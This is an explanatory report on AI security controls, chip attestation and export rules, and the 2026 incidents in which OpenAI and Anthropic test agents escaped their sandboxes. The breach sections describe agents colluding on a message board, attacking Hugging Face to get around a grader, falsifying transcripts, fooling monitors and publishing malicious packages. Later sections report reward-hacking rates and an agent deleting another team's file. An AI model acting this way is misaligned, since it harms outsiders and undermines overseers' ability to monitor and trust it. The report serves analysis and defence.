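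Isolation costs money and makes tests less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web may perform worse without it, so a developer could underestimate what the model can do. This gives testers a legitimate reason to loosen the controls. EFF traces the 2026 breaches partly to tests on machines with internet access.

### Confidential computing and attestation

To lock weights to approved hardware, the chip measures its software and signs the result with its private key, and a verifier checks this evidence before releasing the decryption key. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the hardware hashes the next piece of software before running it, that piece does the same for the one after it, and so on. The hardware combines the hashes into one running record, which the verifier compares with the record that approved software would produce.

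The running record follows a simple rule:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Software that loads later can add to the record but can't set it back to an earlier value, so if someone has tampered with a program that loads early, the final record won't match the expected value, whatever loads afterwards. An AI server usually needs evidence from both its main processor and its AI chips, and it has to encrypt the data that passes between them, which slows it down somewhat.

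A successful check proves only that a genuine chip has recently started the approved software. The software could still contain a flaw, and an attacker who exploits it after start-up may leave the record unchanged. The check also does not show where the chip is, what the owner's other machines are doing, or how a model behaves. A model with a backdoor still produces a valid measurement, and a prompt injection changes only the model's input.

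Even the narrow proof fails if someone extracts the signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from parts costing less than $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Because the processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address identically, the researchers could match patterns and eventually recover signing keys. They could then forge evidence that passed the usual checks, which also undermined the protection of Nvidia AI chips attached to such processors. Another attack from that autumn, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50 on servers with an older type of memory.

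These attacks require someone to open the server, so confidential computing still protects against an intruder who comes in over the network, or a cloud employee who can log in to a machine but can't physically reach it. Guarding the building strengthens that protection, which is a good reason to combine confidential computing with RAND's physical controls. The protection is much weaker if the suspect owns the building.

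Nevo wants public funding to bring attestation and protection against physical attacks to at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At that level, engineers have tested the components in realistic conditions. Basic confidential computing is already on sale, so he focuses on versions that can resist a well-equipped attacker across a whole cluster.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

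Cloud providers can check their customers' identities, as API services do. Before renting out a large number of chips, they also have reason to trace who ultimately owns the customer's business and ask what the chips are for. They can then monitor whether the customer uses the chips as stated.

A provider can learn a good deal without reading the customer's files. It knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and can estimate the size of a training run:

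total operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days and uses 40% of their capacity performs about 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of common outside estimates for GPT-4. From this total, the provider can infer that the customer may be training a fairly large model, but not whether the model will forecast the weather or design weapons. To find out, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, which may contain trade secrets or medical records. Confidential computing is meant to protect customers by making such inspection impossible, so it also limits what the provider can check.

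A determined customer can get around these checks much as distillers get around API limits, by renting through a newly formed company with a respectable director or by dividing the work among several providers so that none sees all of it. Thorough ownership checks are also expensive for small providers, which may lose honest customers to competitors that ask fewer questions.

US authorities suspect Singapore's Megaspeed International, which provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the US government's account, as set out in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, only after the Commerce Department had begun investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025.

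US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, made some customer checks a legal duty. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by companies in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Advanced chips for data centres that supply a significant amount of computing power to such companies now need a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

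Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by listing one cluster as several. A customer that rents 500 chips from each of three unconnected operators might still go undetected.

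An earlier export rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, made some chip sales to China conditional on the recipient screening its own users to stop prohibited parties from getting remote access. The US government therefore relies on a company in China to apply American restrictions, and it will struggle to verify that the company does.

### Finding out where chips are

Customer checks don't help if a buyer takes delivery in a permitted country and ships the chips on to a prohibited one. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that such smuggling is hard to catch because the chips pass through many companies and countries and the Bureau of Industry and Security has very limited resources. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to carry or come with a way to verify their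 location.

The bill does not specify a method. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, signed statements from companies, and location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the inspection option because the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound because a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back for the day.

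Location signals work by timing. A reference server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. Since no signal can exceed a certain speed, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply. Delays such as network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, so an honest owner may sometimes have to repeat the test. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software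 update. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, though not Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia.

Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Foster is not neutral, but the demonstration makes his account easier to believe. As of 2026, the technique probably works on chips whose owners cooperate. Nobody has yet shown how well it works across a very large number of chips when some owners are trying to defeat it.

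Those owners can keep a chip offline or refuse to answer, which looks suspicious but doesn't stop the chip from working. They can also extract its private key and put the key on a computer in the approved location, which then replies on the chip's behalf. The physical attacks of 2025 make that a realistic worry, though they targeted processors rather than the AI chips' own keys. Extracting a key would also take time and skill for each chip, which might deter small smugglers more than a state.

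Opponents of tracking also worry that it would give hackers or the US government secret access to customers' machines. CAIS Action Fund replies that the software would be transparent, would remain under the owner's control and would use Nvidia's existing management channels. This answers the objection fairly well, but it also means that an owner could turn the software off. The check would reduce privacy modestly, since it reveals a data centre's rough location but nothing about the work done inside it.

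### Chips that enforce limits

Some proposals would let chips prevent forbidden uses as well as reveal them. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan was to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (Shah, 2024) describes further ideas from researchers at OpenAI and several universities. One was to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which would leave each group useful for ordinary work but make it hard to combine thousands of chips for a large training run. Other ideas were to disable chips remotely or have them accept only users with a signed certificate.

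Parts of this have a technical precedent. Intel already sold server chips with features that customers could switch on by subscription, so a manufacturer can control some functions after a sale. The data cap was much less developed, and the researchers did not settle on a limit. They also warned that remote enforcement might "only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high".

Their caution makes sense. Anyone who stole the means of disabling chips could shut down data centres around the world, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. Chipmakers compete on speed and have little wish to sell a product with a built-in brake. Buyers abroad would also have a strong reason to look for chips that Washington couldn't turn off. The Chip Security Act avoids this fight. Its text, as CAIS Action Fund quotes it, may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions,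 "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.)

### Which of these controls need a mandate

Companies track chips voluntarily when it protects their property. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its in-house AI chips to guard against theft. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to use the tool, so a smuggler can decline it.

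Nvidia could make location checks a condition of sale without any statute. However, the checks would annoy honest customers and drive away dishonest ones, and a competitor that didn't require them could sell to both. The Chip Security Act would remove that disadvantage among companies under US jurisdiction. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House committee's version of the act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that chipmakers could choose any feasible mechanism. Chipmakers would also have to tell the department if a chip was found in the wrong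 place.

Cloud providers can check their customers voluntarily, and careful ones will, to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. But a check meant to catch customers the provider would happily serve needs to be a legal duty, as it is under the November rule. Even voluntary reporting may need legislation. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a June bill that would amend the law to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors said that companies needed the "legal clarity".

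Location checks and customer checks of this kind use ordinary security techniques, but they become regulation once the state requires them, and without the requirement they would miss the people they are meant to catch. RAND's baseline controls and confidential computing are different because they mainly protect the company that uses them and its customers. Isolated test environments fall in between. Any developer could build a good one without a law, but when a model escapes, much of the harm falls on strangers, as it did on Hugging Face, so developers have less reason of their own to pay for isolation than for guarding their weights.

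## The 2026 test-environment breaches

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computers. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with its safeguards on. The other was a research prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never planned to release it.

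### What the agents did

Agents running on these models reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems using login credentials that its users had exposed online and flaws in its software. They ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a private file from a user's account. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

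The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead.

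OpenAI says that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the codes that prove a task is complete, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

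Faulty tasks made this more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### How long detection took

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first got in. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

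At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection 12 days after the agents first accessed the internet in July and nine days after they first entered Hugging Face.

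OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in on an internal server that supplied software to the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw involved and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

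The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports OpenAI's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one training task, an agent received a reward for copying a hidden reference answer.

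### Weak safeguards and later repairs

OpenAI's environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach the software server, which did have one. Many test runs shared the same login to that server. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding work inside the company and largely left out research tests. Responders also had no quick way to halt every run of a particular test.

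The models also lacked the instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives them in its coding product. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding those instructions and the product's surrounding software cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it obtained them.

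Hugging Face's own systems could be made to run code hidden in an uploaded dataset. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that a single shared credential carried full administrator rights, and that the attack involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

OpenAI has since removed the software server from this environment and blocked ExploitGym. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. OpenAI also shut down the research prototype and locked away its weights. Staff now receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

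Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has disclosed several other incidents, mostly without detection times. The day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it reported that a pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and "a few" more in other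 evaluations. In August OpenAI described further incidents in tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access to make the test more realistic.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and began reviewing 141,006 past runs because of OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

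All four breaches took place in test environments built by the same outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it.
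- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

Anthropic immediately reached two of the three organisations in the first batch, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The UK institute also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which internet access was again deliberate.

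### Would basic precautions have prevented the breaches?

Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues at EFF base their claim about longstanding practices on the OpenAI and METR reports. METR's report is weak support because OpenAI and METR had agreed not to investigate how effective the safeguards were. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says no unmarked removal mattered to its conclusions. The companies' own lists of what went wrong are better evidence.

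| Failure | Control that addresses it | Is the remedy established? |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration mistake left Anthropic's tests online | Block outgoing traffic by default and check before every test | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents could reach a server with internet access | Copy the necessary software into the isolated environment beforehand | Yes |
| Many test runs shared one login | Separate credentials with minimal rights | Yes |
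| Staff saw warnings but let tests continue or restarted them | Stop the test until someone has explained the warning | Yes |
| Hugging Face's systems ran code hidden in datasets | Process untrusted files in isolation | Yes |
| One Hugging Face credential had full administrator rights | Least privilege | Yes |
| Agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about | Several independent barriers | Partly, since each barrier may have unknown flaws too |
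| Companies did not reliably watch tests as they ran | Automatic monitoring that can end a run | Partly, since a model can mislead some monitors |
| Some tasks had no solution | Confirm that each task is solvable | Partly, since this can be hard to prove |
| Evaluators gave models internet access on purpose | Detect and stop actions outside the agreed targets | No |
| Models were willing to attack strangers to finish a task | Training that makes models respect limits | No |

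EFF's claim is strongest for Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic itself believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The connection was already open, so no model had to find a way out.

Basic precautions would probably have prevented OpenAI's breach too, though this is less certain than for Anthropic's because OpenAI's agents found a new flaw within days of the company blocking an old one. No software update can fix a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. But a sealed environment with its own copies of the software would have put the server out of the agents' reach, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June or 5 July without any new technology.

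Monitoring is less settled than EFF's phrase "longstanding best practices" suggests. Anthropic tested several monitors on its first three incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. A new kind that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

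The records that monitors depend on may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, but a developer relying on logs would need to know which logs an agent can change.

The last row of the table is about the models themselves. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is an improvement, but it is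 still too high if the model's behavior is the only barrier between a test and the internet. Containment can limit the damage from such a model, but it doesn't make the model less likely to attempt harmful actions.

### Provos's analysis of 70 breaches

Evidence from ordinary break-ins also supports relying on basic controls. Provos (2026), a security engineer, reports in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that three measures could have prevented or "materially impeded" more than 65% of the 70 breaches he analysed. They are hardware-backed authentication, such as a physical key for logging in; allowing a machine to run only approved programs; and default-deny for outgoing connections, the rule that OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments needed. He favours these measures because they can stop an attack even when the underlying flaw is unpatched. He cites a Verizon report that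 companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government listed as known to be exploited.

He reviewed past breaches and judged whether the three measures would have interrupted each one. He doesn't explain how he chose the 70 or how much harder an attack had to become to count as materially impeded, and he gives no separate figure for breaches prevented outright. Because he looked only at breaches, he leaves out companies that had the measures and were never breached, and he doesn't consider the cost of running the measures. His finding is one expert's estimate of what might have helped, published in an article that argues against government control over the release of AI models.

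On 18 July, before anyone had linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, Provos described it as a familiar series of steps at machine speed. His three measures would only partly have protected against it. Default-deny with no exceptions would have kept the agents inside OpenAI's environment. It would probably have done less at Hugging Face, because the agents passed commands to the compromised machines through a dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A physical key protects a person's login, but the agents used credentials issued to programs.

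### Why the precautions were missing

The breaches can be read as good news for those who want to rely on security practice, because most of the failures had a known remedy. OpenAI says in its report that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. The companies have also started to spread these practices. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a common list of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and instructions should state what the model may and may not attack. Before the real test begins, the evaluator should have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision.

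But these companies had not applied the known remedy, even though they were well resourced. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding an administrator-level break-in. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. From April it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

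Supporters of voluntary practice could plausibly argue that Anthropic's lapse was an oversight, and that a statute written in 2025 might have overlooked test environments too. That argument doesn't explain OpenAI's decisions in June and July, when staff had warnings and let the work continue. A legal duty to halt a test after a suspected escape would have applied directly to those decisions, but it would have needed a clear definition of an escape and someone to enforce it.

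The companies improved their controls without a new law, but only after the damage became known. Hugging Face's public notice helped OpenAI trace the attack, and OpenAI's announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found four incidents of its own. This sequence depended on Hugging Face noticing the break-in and choosing to disclose it. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the organisations that Claude broke into, Anthropic might still not know about any of its incidents.

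## Harms that security controls do not reach

Better isolation would have kept Claude and OpenAI's agents off strangers' computers, but an AI system can do harm even if nobody has stolen from it or tampered with it. A customer may want help hurting someone, the model may cut corners or give bad advice, and an employer may use it to reject people unfairly. This is the main objection to relying on security controls, and people who favour them accept it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, wrote in 2023 that securing AI can make deliberate misuse less likely but can't guarantee that AI is safe.

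### Authorised users who mean harm

Access controls can limit who uses an AI system, but they can't control what those users want to do with it. A lawsuit mentioned in PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. If the allegation is true, the gunman got this help without anyone having to breach a system, and the people who were shot had no part in the conversation.

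Developers mainly defend against this by training models to refuse such requests and by filtering what gets past. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the company that ran the prompt injection competition, gives the chance that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) works in one attempt. For help with biological weapons, it was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% and 5.7%. A single attempt will probably fail, but a person can keep trying, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Ordinary account security does help here, because a provider can close an account after a run of refused requests.

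### Agents that cheat without an attacker

An agent can also misbehave when nobody has attacked it or asked it to. The best-measured example is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies an automatic check without doing the job properly. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and published the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
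|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its exact rank near the top means little, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

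GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, but a company that gave it 1,000 tasks as tempting as these should still expect it to cheat on about eight of them, and would need some way of finding those cases.

In one test, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Least privilege could have prevented this by letting the agent delete only its own team's files. It helps much less when an agent stays within its permissions but cheats on the work itself. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, notes that models have hard-coded answers to programming tasks, writing code that produces the expected result without solving the problem. An agent needs permission to write code whether or not it cheats. AISI warns that such cheating could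 mislead users when success is hard to verify. In its own tests of hacking ability, all five frontier models tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what the user intended. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to deceive someone or hide what it was doing. Developers can't easily train this behaviour away, because reinforcement learning tends to make it more common.

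Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A monitor that blocks a cheat but leaves it in a shared record could therefore help it spread. Keeping agents apart, an ordinary security measure, should slow the spread, but companies often use teams of agents so that the agents can build on each other's work.

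### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts after coordinating with one another. The states share the same counsel and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

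The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces users' delusions and helps people plan violent attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abusing that trust. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions. Its petition cites parents who say their teenage son died from taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

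None of these harms requires a breach. The teenager has logged in with the right password, encryption protects the conversation and the log records it accurately. The states' core allegation, according to IAPP's summary, is that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing its products as safe. Part of their case does concern security, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) explains, because they also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies.

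OpenAI replies that its protections for young users, which include parental controls and reminders to take a break, lead the industry. It says it will keep adding to them, although "no system can be perfect". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claims that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. The average is weak evidence about the few who spend hours a day on it, who are probably most at risk. OpenAI's better point is that it released a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before then. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of its protections don't work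 as intended.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm is acceptable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to decide for themselves. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, quoted this when she announced the suit and said the attorneys general refused to accept it. A security standard can specify who may read a conversation, but it can't settle this disagreement or specify how a chatbot should answer a fifteen-year-old who asks about suicide.

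### Unfair decisions and people outside the contract

Security controls do even less to prevent unfair decisions. Derek Mobley, an American jobseeker over 40, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using Workday's recruitment software, and that its screening tools discriminated against older applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. If Mobley is right, the software could have rejected those applicants without any security control failing. Restricting access to the software's records might make such discrimination harder for outsiders to detect.

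People who have no contract with a developer can't protect themselves by choosing a different product. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, but better security at OpenAI would have protected it. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were making sexually explicit images of people who had not consented. Keeping intruders out of xAI would not have protected those people, because Grok's own users were making the images. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 35 attorneys general wrote to demand stronger action from xAI.

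### Open weights

In all these cases the developer still controls the model and can change it. A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up that control. Controls on theft and access no longer apply, and the developer can't monitor people who download the weights, just as it couldn't monitor a thief.

*Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on government control of AI, explains why this worries officials. The US government accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic showed how classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests, would make the model refuse them. Leicht argues that this approach can never work for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train the guardrails out. A developer can instead try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model, but others may be able to put it back by training the model further on their own data.

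A few controls still help after a developer publishes a model. The developer can vet the training data and test for dangerous abilities before release, and can sign the files to guard against tampering. These measures help honest users but don't stop dishonest ones from misusing the model. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the developer can't recall the copies.

Openness has security benefits, though. Hugging Face could analyse the attack with an open-weight model, so it didn't have to persuade a supplier that it was the victim or send evidence of the break-in to anyone else. Published weights also let outside researchers look for backdoors, and let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to an outside company.

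Leicht's case for openness is more political. If only a few companies and government agencies have powerful AI, they may use it to keep others from getting it, and Leicht would tolerate much more misuse to let more of the world take part. But Leicht also warns against treating the 2026 incidents as proof that closed models are the dangerous ones. The most careful companies had the accidents because they had the most capable models, and on current trends people with bad intentions will eventually have models that are just as capable. Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ability so that nobody can easily train the dangerous ones back in. If that worked, it would greatly strengthen the case for openness. Until then, publishing weights seems worth the risk for models well behind the frontier, which give attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, but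 much less so for the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of security controls can reply that these measures limit misuse and misbehaviour as well as theft. CSET made this point in 2023, noting that an API can reject or monitor requests for hacking code. The reply holds where harm depends on an action that software can block, such as an agent deleting another team's files or a banned customer opening a new account. It is weaker where the harm comes from an answer that the user was entitled to ask for. A filter can look for signs that someone is suicidal, but deciding how the chatbot should respond takes knowledge of mental health more than of networks. Even if the filter is called a security control, the case for relying on security was that engineers already knew what to do, and there is much less established practice for deciding how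 a chatbot should respond. Monitoring also reduces privacy, since a provider can spot someone planning an attack only by examining private conversations.

The other reply is that existing law covers much of the rest. The privacy group EPIC insists in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption". Florida sued OpenAI in June, asking the court to find that the company breached its duty of care to consumers and that its marketing and distribution of ChatGPT are a public nuisance. Bloomberg Government describes Kentucky's earlier suit over chatbots as a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws.

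This reply is strongest on harm to users, where the states sued without waiting for an AI statute. It also holds fairly well for hiring, because discrimination law applies whether a person or a program does the screening. Enforcement is less certain, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. That leaves more of these cases to private plaintiffs such as Mobley. The reply is weakest for third parties. Consumer law mainly protects customers, and many of the people in the Grok images were presumably not customers of xAI. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 to make publishing such images a federal crime, including those made with AI, which suggests that legislators thought existing law left a gap.

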